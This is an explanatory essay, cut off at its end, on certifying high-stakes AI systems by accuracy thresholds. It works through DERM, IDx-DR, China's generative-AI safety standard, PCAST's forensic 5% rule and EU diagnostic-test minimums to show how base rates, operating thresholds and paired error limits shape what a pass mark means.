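# Single accuracy thresholds as certification standards for high-stakes AI

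## What it means to certify a system by one accuracy figure

To certify a product, a regulator or a state-authorised private body examines it before use and decides whether its maker may sell it and whether others may rely on it. The examination can be extensive. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas and colleagues, 2023) reports that the British body SGS certified DERM, an AI system that checks photographs of skin lesions for cancer, in June 2022 after an in-depth review of its maker's quality management and technical documentation. The 2024 EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" before they go on sale, using "accuracy" broadly to mean how well a system performs its intended task. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out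 that the Act prescribes neither a measure nor a number, and that most providers may assess their own compliance.

A pass mark is the performance figure that a regulator requires before certifying a system. The simplest kind is an accuracy threshold, such as getting at least 99% of test cases right. Whoever sets this figure also decides several other matters, often without saying so, and a small table can show what they are.

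### The four outcomes

Suppose a system classifies people as positive or negative for some condition. Testers run it on cases whose true answers they know. Each result is then a true positive, a false positive, a true negative or a false negative.

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| **System reports positive** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **System reports negative** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

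The basic measures are all ratios of these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the system gets right | (TP + TN) / all cases |
| Sensitivity | Share of true positive cases that it reports as positive | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Specificity | Share of true negative cases that it reports as negative | TN / (TN + FP) |
| False positive rate | Share of true negative cases that it reports as positive | FP / (FP + TN), or 1 − specificity |
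| Base rate | Share of all cases in which the condition is present | (TP + FN) / all cases |
| Positive predictive value | Share of positive reports that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Negative predictive value | Share of negative reports that are correct | TN / (TN + FN) |

Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", and medicine calls the base rate "prevalence".

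Sensitivity is calculated from one column of the outcome table, the people with the condition, and specificity from the other, the people without it. Predictive values are calculated from a row, which includes both groups, so they change with how common the condition is. The US Food and Drug Administration's page *EUA Authorized Serology Test Performance* lists the ADVAITE rapid Covid-19 antibody test with 90.0% sensitivity and 95.2% specificity. Where 5% of people have antibodies, the test's positive predictive value is 49.6%, so about half of its positive results are wrong. Where half of people have antibodies, the value is 94.9%.

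A system's accuracy depends on how the condition it is meant to detect is defined. Thomas and colleagues, some of whom work for DERM's maker, scored one version of the system against three definitions, using the same 2,585 lesions from a Birmingham hospital trust. Their counts give an accuracy of 81% if the target is melanoma (the most dangerous common skin cancer), 67% if it is any skin cancer, and 78% if it is anything a specialist ought to see, including precancerous lesions.

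Accuracy also has the base rate built into it. Out of N cases, the number of true positives is N × base rate × sensitivity, and the number of true negatives is N × (1 − base rate) × specificity. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity.

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of people in the test with and without the condition. If 1% of them have the condition, specificity gets 99% of the weight and sensitivity hardly affects accuracy.

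### A 99% pass mark and a useless system

Take 10,000 people, of whom 1%, or 100, have the condition. One system always answers "no". Another has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

| | Always "no" | 90% sensitivity, 97% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 90 |
| False negatives | 100 | 10 |
| False positives | 0 | 297 |
| True negatives | 9,900 | 9,603 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.9% |
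| Positive predictive value | none (no positives) | 23% |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have a disease. A system that always answers "no" is 99% accurate and meets a 99% threshold, while a system that finds 90 of the 100 cases can fail it. In general, a system is more accurate than one that always answers "no" only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, meaning that its positive predictive value is above one half. This is because always answering "no" misses every case the other system finds but is correct for every healthy person it wrongly flags. At 90% sensitivity, being more accurate requires a specificity above about 99.1%, or fewer than 90 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy people.

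It is unclear how much this example counts against pass marks in general. If half the people in the test group had the condition, always answering "no" would score 50% and the other system 93.5%, so a pass mark of 90% would separate them correctly. The problem in the example comes from setting the pass mark without considering the base rate. A regulator can avoid it by specifying the make-up of the test set, but the 93.5% then applies to that mix of cases, and users who see the condition in one of every hundred cases will get a different figure.

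### The app with "99.8% accuracy"

DERM is also the best-known recent case of an impressive single accuracy figure. The Associated Press reported in *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate in ruling out cancer* (2025) that the app's British maker, Skin Analytics, had received regulatory approval. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open their paper with the 99.8% claim and observe that melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system that always predicted its absence would score about as well.

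That is right about accuracy, but 99.8% does not seem to have been an accuracy at all. The same figure appears in NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by Edge Health for the English health service, and there it is a negative predictive value for melanoma. Of the lesions that DERM reported as not melanoma, 99.8% were indeed not melanoma. The white paper also gives the full table, for 33,693 lesions at ten hospital sites:

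| | Melanoma | Not melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| **DERM reports melanoma** | 776 | 5,973 |
| **DERM reports not melanoma** | 59 | 26,885 |

DERM's sensitivity for melanoma was 92.9% and its specificity was 81.8%, and 2.5% of the lesions were melanomas. Together these figures give an accuracy of 82.1%. Answering "no" for every lesion would have been 97.5% accurate. Only 11.5% of the lesions that DERM reported as melanoma were melanoma.

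By accuracy, then, DERM is about fifteen points worse than no test at all, even though it picked out 776 of 835 melanomas. Most of its errors are false positives, largely by design. Thomas and colleagues explain that DERM reports the most dangerous diagnosis a lesion might plausibly have, even when a harmless one is more likely. In the hospitals they studied, a false positive kept a patient in the queue for a dermatologist, while a false negative could send someone home with a melanoma. Of the 59 false negatives in the white paper, 19 went to a dermatologist anyway because DERM had flagged them as some other suspicious lesion.

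Negative predictive value is a more sensible measure for a system whose job is to discharge patients with harmless lesions, and the white paper proposes a target of 99%. It bases this on dermatologists, who reached 98.9% in two face-to-face studies where melanoma was about as common as among DERM's patients, and it presents the target as a starting point, not a fixed benchmark. This would be a better pass mark than accuracy here, because always answering "no" has a negative predictive value of 97.5% in this population and would fail. But it would fail only because family doctors had already selected these patients for referral. In any group where fewer than 1% of lesions are melanomas, always answering "no" would also meet the 99% target.

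### Two kinds of threshold

Most systems of this sort compute a score for each case and report a positive when the score is above a set level, the operating threshold. The developer sets this threshold, while the regulator's pass mark applies to the performance that results. In practice both are called "thresholds", which causes much confusion. Thomas and colleagues report that DERM's developer set its operating thresholds to reach a sensitivity of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, a less dangerous cancer.

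Lowering the operating threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, gives the example of diabetes. If doctors diagnose it at a lower level of fasting blood sugar, sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down. The table below shows how the system from the worked example might behave at three thresholds. The middle row is the original setting, and the other two are invented but follow a typical pattern.

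| Operating threshold | True positives (of 100) | False positives (of 9,900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 33 | 99.3% |
| Middle | 90 | 297 | 96.9% |
| Low | 98 | 990 | 90.1% |

A developer whose system fails the 99% pass mark can pass without improving the system, by raising the operating threshold so that it misses 40 people instead of 10. Lowering the threshold from the high setting to the middle one finds 30 more people but adds 264 false alarms, about nine for each person found. Many doctors would accept that trade for a deadly, treatable disease and refuse it for a trivial one. An accuracy standard favors the high setting in both cases because it weights missed cases and false alarms equally.

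The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible operating threshold. At one end, the threshold is so high that no score exceeds it, and both rates are zero. Every score-based system therefore has a setting at which it labels every case negative, like the useless system in the worked example. At the other end, it labels every case positive, and both rates are 100%. If the scores carry no information, the curve is a straight diagonal between these ends. A better system has a curve that bows further above the diagonal.

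Moving along a curve is a different thing from getting a better one. When DERM's developer replaced one version with the next, specificity for melanoma in Birmingham rose from 58.8% to 80.9%, while sensitivity went from 95.0% to 100%. No change of operating threshold alone could improve both on the same patients. (The two versions saw different patients, and the second met only 58 melanomas, so the size of the gain is uncertain.)

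Researchers often reduce the ROC curve to the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The area is useful for comparing designs but is an awkward basis for certification, because hospitals and police forces use a system at one setting, and the area is the same whichever setting they choose.

Test results therefore apply to a system at a particular operating threshold. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*, faced this problem when they reviewed DERM for the body that advises the English health service on new technology. They estimated a pooled sensitivity of 96.1% for any skin cancer, at a specificity of 65.4%. But the company behind DERM told them that the version then in use had different thresholds from the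 versions in the studies, and they concluded that it was uncertain how far the results applied to current practice.

### What a single result is worth

The measures so far describe a system's record over many cases. A doctor or a court usually has one result and wants to know what to make of it. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the number of times more probable that result is if the condition is present than if it is absent:

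likelihood ratio of a positive = sensitivity / false positive rate.

For the system with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity this is 0.90 / 0.03, or 30. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, takes a simple form when one writes probabilities as odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

With a base rate of 1%, the odds before the test are 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies them by 30, giving odds of 30 to 99. That is a probability of 30/129, or 23%, which matches the positive predictive value in the worked example. If the odds had started even, the same result would have raised them to 30 to 1, a probability of 97%.

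A negative result also has a likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. A system that always answers "no" is certain to do so whether or not the condition is present, so its ratio is exactly 1 and the odds do not change. Its answers therefore provide no evidence about anyone, despite its 99% accuracy. By DERM's counts, a positive result for melanoma multiplies the odds by about 5, a modest increase that leaves them at 1:8. A negative result divides the odds by nearly 12, from about 1:40 to about 1:450. DERM is therefore better at ruling melanoma out than ruling it in, which a buyer could not learn from either its 82.1% accuracy or the advertised 99.8%.

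There are five positions on what a regulator should ask for: a single numerical pass mark, separate limits on each kind of error, a measure of how much a result should change belief, a judgement based on the consequences of errors, or declared performance with continued monitoring. Their proponents disagree on whether certification can ignore the base rate, how to count cases in which the system gives no answer, how much testing is needed to show that a system meets a threshold, and whether test results hold in actual use and for every group of people.

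## The case for a single numerical pass mark

The simplest position is that a regulator should publish one number and refuse to certify any system that misses it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for this. It argues that governments now require AI developers to keep risk "acceptable" without saying how much risk that is. Developers respond with oversight logs, appointed officers and written procedures, none of which contains a claim that a test could refute. A published failure rate would hold every developer to the same figure, and anyone could retest a system against it to confirm or refute the certificate.

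Levy and Perl's other argument is about who decides how much failure to accept. Every system fails sometimes, so somebody always makes that choice. Without a public number, the developer makes it, perhaps by picking an operating threshold, and nobody outside the company sees it. Levy and Perl compare the number they want to a speed limit. Driving below the limit does not guarantee safety, but the limit reflects a rate of accidents that society tolerates in exchange for getting around. Setting a number for AI would force people to debate openly how much failure to accept before the system goes on sale.

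### How the certificate would work

Levy and Perl divide certification into two stages. In Stage One, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure (δ) and the range of input variation over which the system must stay within that limit (ε). For a camera, ε might include glare and sensor noise, and for a chatbot, different phrasings of the same request. They cite earlier work, co-written by Perl, in which small changes to the form of a prompt switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. Testing on one fixed set of prompts would not have revealed this.

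In Stage Two, the developer tests the system as a black box, feeding it inputs and reading its outputs without looking inside. The test uses a method from Levy and Katz's *RoMA* (2021) and an extension called gRoMA. For an image classifier, it goes like this:

1. Take an image that the system classifies correctly and make many randomly altered copies, all within ε.
2. Run the copies through the system and record how much confidence it gives to the most likely wrong answer each time.
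3. Check that these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, apply a mathematical transformation that often makes them do so.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer's confidence would rise high enough to count as a failure.
5. Repeat this for a random sample of images in the same category, average the results and add a safety margin. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

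The fourth step is attractive because it lets a tester estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the test. Suppose the wrong answer's confidence averages 0.20 over a thousand copies, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a copy fails if that confidence reaches 0.50. The failure threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normal curve puts only about one result in a billion that far out. The tester therefore gets an estimated failure rate of one in a billion from a thousand copies, none of which failed.

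The estimate depends on the assumed curve, though. A logistic distribution is also bell-shaped and looks much like a normal one near the middle, but with the same average and standard deviation, it would put the failure rate at about one in 53,000, some 19,000 times higher.

The safety margin in the last step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem that limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. For n images and a chance α of being wrong,

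margin = √( ln(1/α) / 2n ).

With 1,000 images and 99% confidence, the margin added to the estimated failure rate is 4.8 percentage points, so a system with an estimate of 1% could only get a certificate for 5.8%. Levy and Perl concede that this caution may keep safe systems off the market. Because of the margin, certifying a rate of one failure in a billion would also take far more images than anyone could collect.

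Some evidence suggests that the method works at ordinary failure rates. On networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, its estimates were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. On a language model given text with random typing errors, it estimated that 94.44% and 93.94% of outputs would hold up. The true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%, so the estimates were close even though the scores were not normally distributed. These are good results for a regulator who wants to tell 94% from 90%, but they are little evidence about failure rates of one in a billion, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point is a million times larger than that.

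A more basic problem is that the procedure starts with images the system already gets right. It therefore measures how often a disturbance turns a right answer into a wrong one, not how often the system is wrong. If a pedestrian detector missed one person in ten in perfect weather, those misses would not count against it, because the images would never enter the sample. Levy and Perl describe the result as a bound on the system's "true failure rate", but a regulator would also need an ordinary error rate.

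### One failure in a billion hours

Levy and Perl take their model from aviation, where the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to a goal of fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in every 10 million hours. Assuming that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion.

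So the figure applies to each type of failure separately, and only to the worst types. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sets limits that depend on the harm:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress to passengers, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
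| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA calls these numbers guidelines and warns that meeting them is "not necessarily sufficient" to show that a design complies. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, which pushes manufacturers towards backup systems. It accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, so it lets manufacturers of such systems rely on "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing down requirements, checking them and verifying that the design meets them.

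Aviation is an awkward precedent for a single pass mark. Levy and Perl point out that no commercial aircraft crash has been blamed on a failure in software developed under DO-178, the industry's software standard. But DO-178 is one of the FAA's examples of development assurance, so its record is evidence for controlling how engineers build software. Levy and Perl want a sampling test to replace that kind of inspection for neural networks. Aviation supports their claim that an industry can accept a publicly stated figure for tolerable risk, but it offers much less support for certifying a system on that figure alone.

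### The braking example

To show the framework in use, Levy and Perl apply it to a camera system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among three kinds of disturbance: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. Each kind gets a weight for how often the car will meet it, and the weighted failure rates must add up to no more than δ:

Σ (exposure weight × probability of failure under that disturbance) ≤ δ.

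Suppose noise is always present, glare affects a tenth of driving and scratches affect a hundredth. The regulator could then allow failure rates of 0.5, 2 and 30 in a billion, respectively. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, these rates add up to 1 in a billion (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3). If a system fails under glare, its developer knows to retrain it for that condition.

Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate, so it does not show that any braking system could pass. They also do not convert between the limit, which is per hour, and the test result, which is a probability per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour.

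They also acknowledge that the certificate does not cover fairness, explainability, deliberate attacks or inputs outside ε, and that random sampling can miss a small cluster of inputs on which the system fails badly. The formal guarantee also fails if the scores are not normally distributed. One remedy they propose is to narrow ε until the scores are normally distributed and flag whatever is left uncertified. That is honest, but the standard would no longer be fully fixed in advance, because the test results would help decide what the test covers.

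### China's 90% rule

Levy and Perl write that no major framework puts a number on acceptable risk. China has had several since 1 November 2025, when the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It lists 31 risks, ranging from incitement to overthrow the socialist system, through discrimination and breach of copyright, to unhelpful answers in services such as medical advice. Its main numerical tests are these:

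| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Outputs, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
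| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

Testers draw the questions at random from three banks, which they must update at least monthly. The bank for testing outputs holds at least 2,000 questions, and the two for testing refusals hold at least 500 each. The questions a service should answer include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and beliefs, so a general-purpose service cannot pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.

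With only the 90% rule, a chatbot that refused every question could score 100%, much like the medical system that always answers "no". The drafters needed a limit on refusals to prevent this. A chatbot can raise its score by refusing more questions, but doing so brings it closer to that limit.

The 90% figure also averages very different harms, whereas an aviation regulator would not let good performance on minor faults make up for a catastrophic one. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a service could fail all 50 on each of three of these risks, including promotion of terrorism, and still expect to score 92.5% if it passed the rest.

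It is also doubtful that the standard binds all developers equally. It fixes the size and coverage of the question banks but not the questions, so two services can face tests of different difficulty. *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), a catalogue entry, lists the standard as "recommended". CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), an overview from a Georgetown University research centre, says it is unclear how far companies will follow such rules as they rush to release new models.

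### The 5% rule in forensic science

Courts have faced a similar question about forensic evidence. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's council of science advisers (PCAST), assessed methods for deciding whether two samples, such as fingerprints or marks on bullets, come from the same source. A false positive is a declared match between samples from different sources. For a method to count as reliable, PCAST wrote, its false positive rate "should certainly be less than 5 percent", and perhaps considerably lower, depending on the use.

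That sentence comes from a statistical appendix and is a small part of what PCAST asked for. Researchers must also measure sensitivity, and PCAST advised suspicion of any method with very low sensitivity. More than one group must test the method, on samples like those in real cases, with examiners who do not know the answers. The people running the studies should have no stake in the outcome, fix their analysis in advance and share their data. Experts should tell the jury how high the error rate could plausibly be, using the upper end of a 95% confidence interval instead of the best estimate.

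In practice, PCAST's decisions depended mostly on these other requirements. The one well-designed study of firearms analysis estimated the false positive rate at 1 in 66, and at most about 1 in 46, well below 5%. PCAST still found that the method fell short, because there was only one such study. It accepted fingerprint analysis based on two studies, although the rate in one could have been as high as 1 in 18, or 5.6%. In a later addendum, PCAST (2017) wrote that the acceptable error rate "depends on context".

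PCAST never explained why it chose 5%. The evidence scholar David Kaye traces the figure to a statistical convention in *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017). In 1926 the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested taking an experimental result seriously if chance alone would produce it no more than once in twenty trials. Many journals adopted that cutoff, and US drug regulators typically use it as the limit on false positives in clinical trials. Kaye thinks PCAST was following a respectable convention, but he doubts that a convention for publishing research should decide what a jury may hear. Criminal law already guards against false convictions by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it applies that standard to the evidence as a whole, not to each item. If the right cutoff depends on what is at stake, choosing it is partly a social judgement. Levy and Perl would say the same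 of δ, which is why they want the authority to defend its choice in public.

Kaye's main objection is that how informative a match is depends on the method's sensitivity as well as its false positive rate. He imagines a method with a false positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 70%, which fails the 5% rule. Yet a match is seven times more likely if the samples share a source than if they do not. If the odds of a shared source were 1 to 2 beforehand, a match raises them to 7 to 2, which takes the probability from 33% to 78%. Kaye argues that a doctor would not discard such a test result and that a jury should not have to either.

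A rule based on false positives alone can also let in worthless evidence. In an earlier post, *The False-Positive Fallacy in the First Opinion to Discuss the PCAST Report* (2016), Kaye describes examiners who declare a match for 2% of pairs from different guns, but also for only 2% of pairs from the same gun. Their false positive rate is low, but their matches are worthless as evidence because they declare them equally often whether or not the gun is the same. The example is unfair to PCAST, which wanted both rates measured, but it does show the risk of relying on one rate alone. Kaye was writing about *United States v. Chester*, in which a federal court mistook a false positive rate of about 2% for the chance that a reported match is wrong. In Kaye's example of 500 pairs from the same gun and 500 from different guns, examiners with a 2% false positive rate who miss 70% of true matches report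 160 matches, of which 10, or 6.25%, are wrong.

### Evidence that jurors overvalue

The best reply to Kaye is that his calculation assumes jurors know the error rates and use them properly. PCAST cites an online experiment in which mock jurors guessed how often a qualified examiner would wrongly match samples from two people. Their average guesses were about 1 in 5.5 million for fingerprints, 1 in a million for bite marks and hair, and 1 in 100,000 for handwriting. The FBI's fingerprint studies suggest an error rate of roughly one in several hundred.

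Errors this large would outweigh the benefit that Kaye describes. Suppose a juror assumes that his method with the 10% false positive rate has a rate of 1 in 100,000. A match should move this juror from 33% to 78%, but it moves them to more than 99.99%. If jurors really think this way, excluding the evidence could bring them closer to the truth than admitting it, even though the evidence is informative. The same could be true of a doctor or police officer who trusts a certified AI system too much, and this is probably the strongest argument for a hard cutoff.

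Kaye proposes telling the jury the error rates. He agrees with PCAST that examiners who rely on personal judgement need rigorous testing, but thinks an expert who openly reports a 10% false positive rate will not seem infallible. The mock jurors' guesses cannot settle this, because they show what people believe about forensic science in general, not what they do after hearing a measured rate. PCAST rejected comparisons with medicine because doctors act for a patient's benefit and with consent, and may follow hunches where expert witnesses may not. But it was responding to forensic scientists who wanted experience to replace testing, and Kaye's hypothetical method has been tested extensively.

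PCAST's own advice on fingerprints also relies on disclosure. PCAST was willing to let jurors hear about a match when the false positive rate might be as high as 1 in 18, if the expert told them so. If jurors can make sensible use of that figure, they could probably do the same with 1 in 10.

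## The case for separate limits on each kind of error

A developer can meet a limit on one kind of error by letting the system make more of the other. Regulators of medical tests therefore often require a test to meet separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity, at an operating threshold the maker fixes before the trial. A system that always answers "no" has a sensitivity of zero, so it fails however rare the disease is.

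Setting minimums for both sensitivity and specificity also guarantees a minimum accuracy. A test with a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 82.5% is at least 82.5% accurate in any group of patients, because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. However, a highly accurate test can still have low sensitivity.

### Two tests with the same overall score

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains what a combined figure hides in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The guidance is non-binding advice on reporting and sets no minimums. It discusses "overall agreement", the share of cases in which a new test gives the same answer as an existing one. The calculation is the same as for accuracy, except that the existing test may itself be wrong. The FDA discourages makers from using this figure on its own,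 and gives an invented example of two tests, each tried on 572 people:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the existing test's positives | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 40 of 41 (97.6%) |
| Agrees with the existing test's negatives | 512 of 513 (99.8%) | 512 of 531 (96.4%) |
| Overall agreement | 552 of 572 (96.5%) | 552 of 572 (96.5%) |

Tests A and B each disagree with the existing test 20 times. If the existing test were always right, Test A would miss 19 sick people and raise one false alarm, while Test B would miss one sick person and raise 19 false alarms. The FDA recommends presenting sensitivity and specificity together because they provide "distinct and equally important information".

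### European minimums for blood tests

The European Union goes further and sets numerical requirements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022), which has applied since July 2024, covers tests for blood groups and specified serious infections. Manufacturers must meet its requirements or, according to the European Commission's *Common specifications* page, show that their own solution is at least as safe and effective.

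For a first-line syphilis test, which doctors may follow with a confirmatory one, the main requirements are these:

| | Minimum sample | Minimum result | Errors allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 200 positive samples, including weak ones and different stages of infection if available | 99.5% | 1 |
| Specificity | 5,000 blood donors from at least two centres | 99.5% | 25 |

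The maker must also try the test on 200 hospital patients and on 100 samples likely to cause errors, such as those from pregnant women or people with lupus. Under the regulation, a false positive affects specificity only if it recurs when the maker repeats the test.

Tests for hepatitis D need 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Tests for variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the human form of mad cow disease, need 99.5% specificity but only 90% sensitivity. The lower sensitivity limit seems to reflect what a maker can feasibly demonstrate at least as much as the harm of an error, since missing this fatal disease is unlikely to matter less than missing syphilis. Patient samples are so scarce that the regulation accepts ten, or as few as six if ten are not available. With ten samples, a single miss lowers sensitivity to 90%.

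Minimums can also stop applying when a test is reclassified. The regulation requires rapid Covid-19 antigen tests to have more than 80% sensitivity and more than 98% specificity, but it applies only to tests in the EU's highest risk class. MedTech Europe's *The Medical Device Coordination Group In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Classification Guidance* (2025) reports that new EU guidance moved these tests into lower classes in March 2025.

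### The IDx-DR trial

The best-known use of paired limits for AI is the trial of IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. It reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease, and no clinician needs to read the images.

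*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of 900 people with diabetes but no diagnosed retinopathy, enrolled at ten US primary care sites. The system's maker paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company. To protect the result, an outside contractor locked the system with its operating threshold already set and denied the company access to it until the trial ended. Ordinary clinic staff took the retinal photographs after four hours of training.

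The reference standard was deliberately demanding. Expert photographers dilated each patient's pupils and took three-dimensional images covering more than twice as much of the retina as IDx-DR's images. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin then graded the photographers' images by majority vote. An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity in an earlier laboratory study, where experts graded the same images that the software analysed. IDx-DR did worse in the trial partly because the readers could see disease that was not visible in its images.

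Of the 900 people, 892 completed the procedures. Another 40 lacked a full grading from the reading centre, and IDx-DR rejected the images of 33 more as too poor, which left 819 for analysis:

| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Stated goal | Level the trial had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% | Below 75% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% | Below 77.5% |

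The system also gave a result for 96.1% of the 852 people with a full grading, a measure that the trial calls "imageability".

Abràmoff and colleagues write that IDx-DR exceeded its goals, yet the confidence interval for sensitivity extends more than three points below the 85% goal. This is possible because the trial tested performance against lower thresholds (see the last column of the table). To succeed, it had to rule out both a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, with at most a 2.5% chance of error on each. The goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity were the "alternative hypotheses", the levels of performance assumed in planning the trial, and they also reflected regulatory requirements.

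The trial is therefore strong evidence that sensitivity is above 75% and weaker evidence that it is above 85%. A system with a true sensitivity of 84% would find at least 173 of 198 cases, as IDx-DR did, in about one trial in nine. A regulator who sets a minimum of 85% needs to say whether the best estimate or the whole confidence interval must exceed it. IDx-DR passes only if the best estimate is enough.

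The sensitivity figure is a little less secure because of the mix of patients in the sample. Midway through, the trial was short of people with retinopathy, so it began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who were more likely to have it. They supplied 101 of the 198 positive cases. The analysis corrected specificity for this change but not sensitivity, which can also depend on the mix of patients because severe disease is easier to detect. IDx-DR found 37 of the 38 cases that threatened sight and 136 of the other 160 (85.0%). A group with fewer severe cases could therefore produce a lower figure, although the trial found no significant link between blood sugar and sensitivity.

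The other difficulty is that the main analysis left some people out. Ten of the 33 patients whose images IDx-DR rejected had the disease, and counting them as missed would lower sensitivity to 83.2%. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that IDx-DR was wrong about all 40 people without a full grading, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, which is below the goal but still high enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 75%.

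None of this makes the authorisation unreasonable. In earlier studies, eye specialists examining patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, measured against the same grading scale, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as recommended. A system with 80% sensitivity in an ordinary clinic could therefore be a large improvement. But that argument depends on the alternatives available to patients, and the 85% figure contains no information about them.

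AEYE-DS, a competitor that detects the same condition and that the FDA cleared in November 2022, had different minimums. Innolitics' *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc*, an entry in a database of FDA decisions, lists them as 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. AEYE-DS reached 93.0% sensitivity and 91.4% specificity with two images per eye. According to Innolitics, the minimums applied to the lower end of the confidence interval. IDx-DR's lower end for sensitivity, 81.8%, would have fallen just short of AEYE-DS's minimum. IDx-DR also had a higher goal for sensitivity than for specificity, the reverse of AEYE-DS.

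### IDx-DR outside the trial

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced a result for only 63.4% of 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. IDx-DR rejected the images of 26.1%, and staff could not obtain images from the remaining 10.5%.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the hospital used the system. In the US trial, staff could try three times, dilate the pupils and try three more times. The German study allowed no dilation, and no second attempt once staff had submitted the images. In the US trial, 64.7% of participants succeeded at the first attempt, which is close to the German figure. IDx-DR achieved 96.1% with retakes and eye drops allowed, so a clinic that doesn't allow them should not expect the same result.

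When IDx-DR gave a result, it rated the disease as more severe than an eye specialist had in 41.0% of patients and less severe in 4.8%. The study used four grades, so these figures count a step from "none" to "mild", which would not have changed the answer in the US trial. They are therefore not false positive and false negative rates. Some of the apparent overestimates could be cases that the specialists missed, but that is unlikely to explain most of them, since specialists who graded the same photographs as IDx-DR disagreed with it in the same direction about as often. For severe disease, sensitivity was 94.4% and specificity was 90.5%.

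How experts define diabetic retinopathy can affect a system's measured accuracy as much as how clinics photograph it. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a review, describes a Dutch study that compared IDx-DR with specialists under two grading systems. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under a European system and 68% under an international one, while its specificity was similar, at 84% and 86%. It would therefore meet an 85% minimum for sensitivity only under the European system.

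Later versions of a product may not have to meet the original minimums. Innolitics' *K213037 · Digital Diagnostics, Inc* records that the FDA cleared a new version of IDx-DR in June 2022 because it was substantially equivalent to an earlier one. The supporting study reused data from the 2017 trial, so it could not show how the new version would perform on other patients.

### A contract that limited only one error

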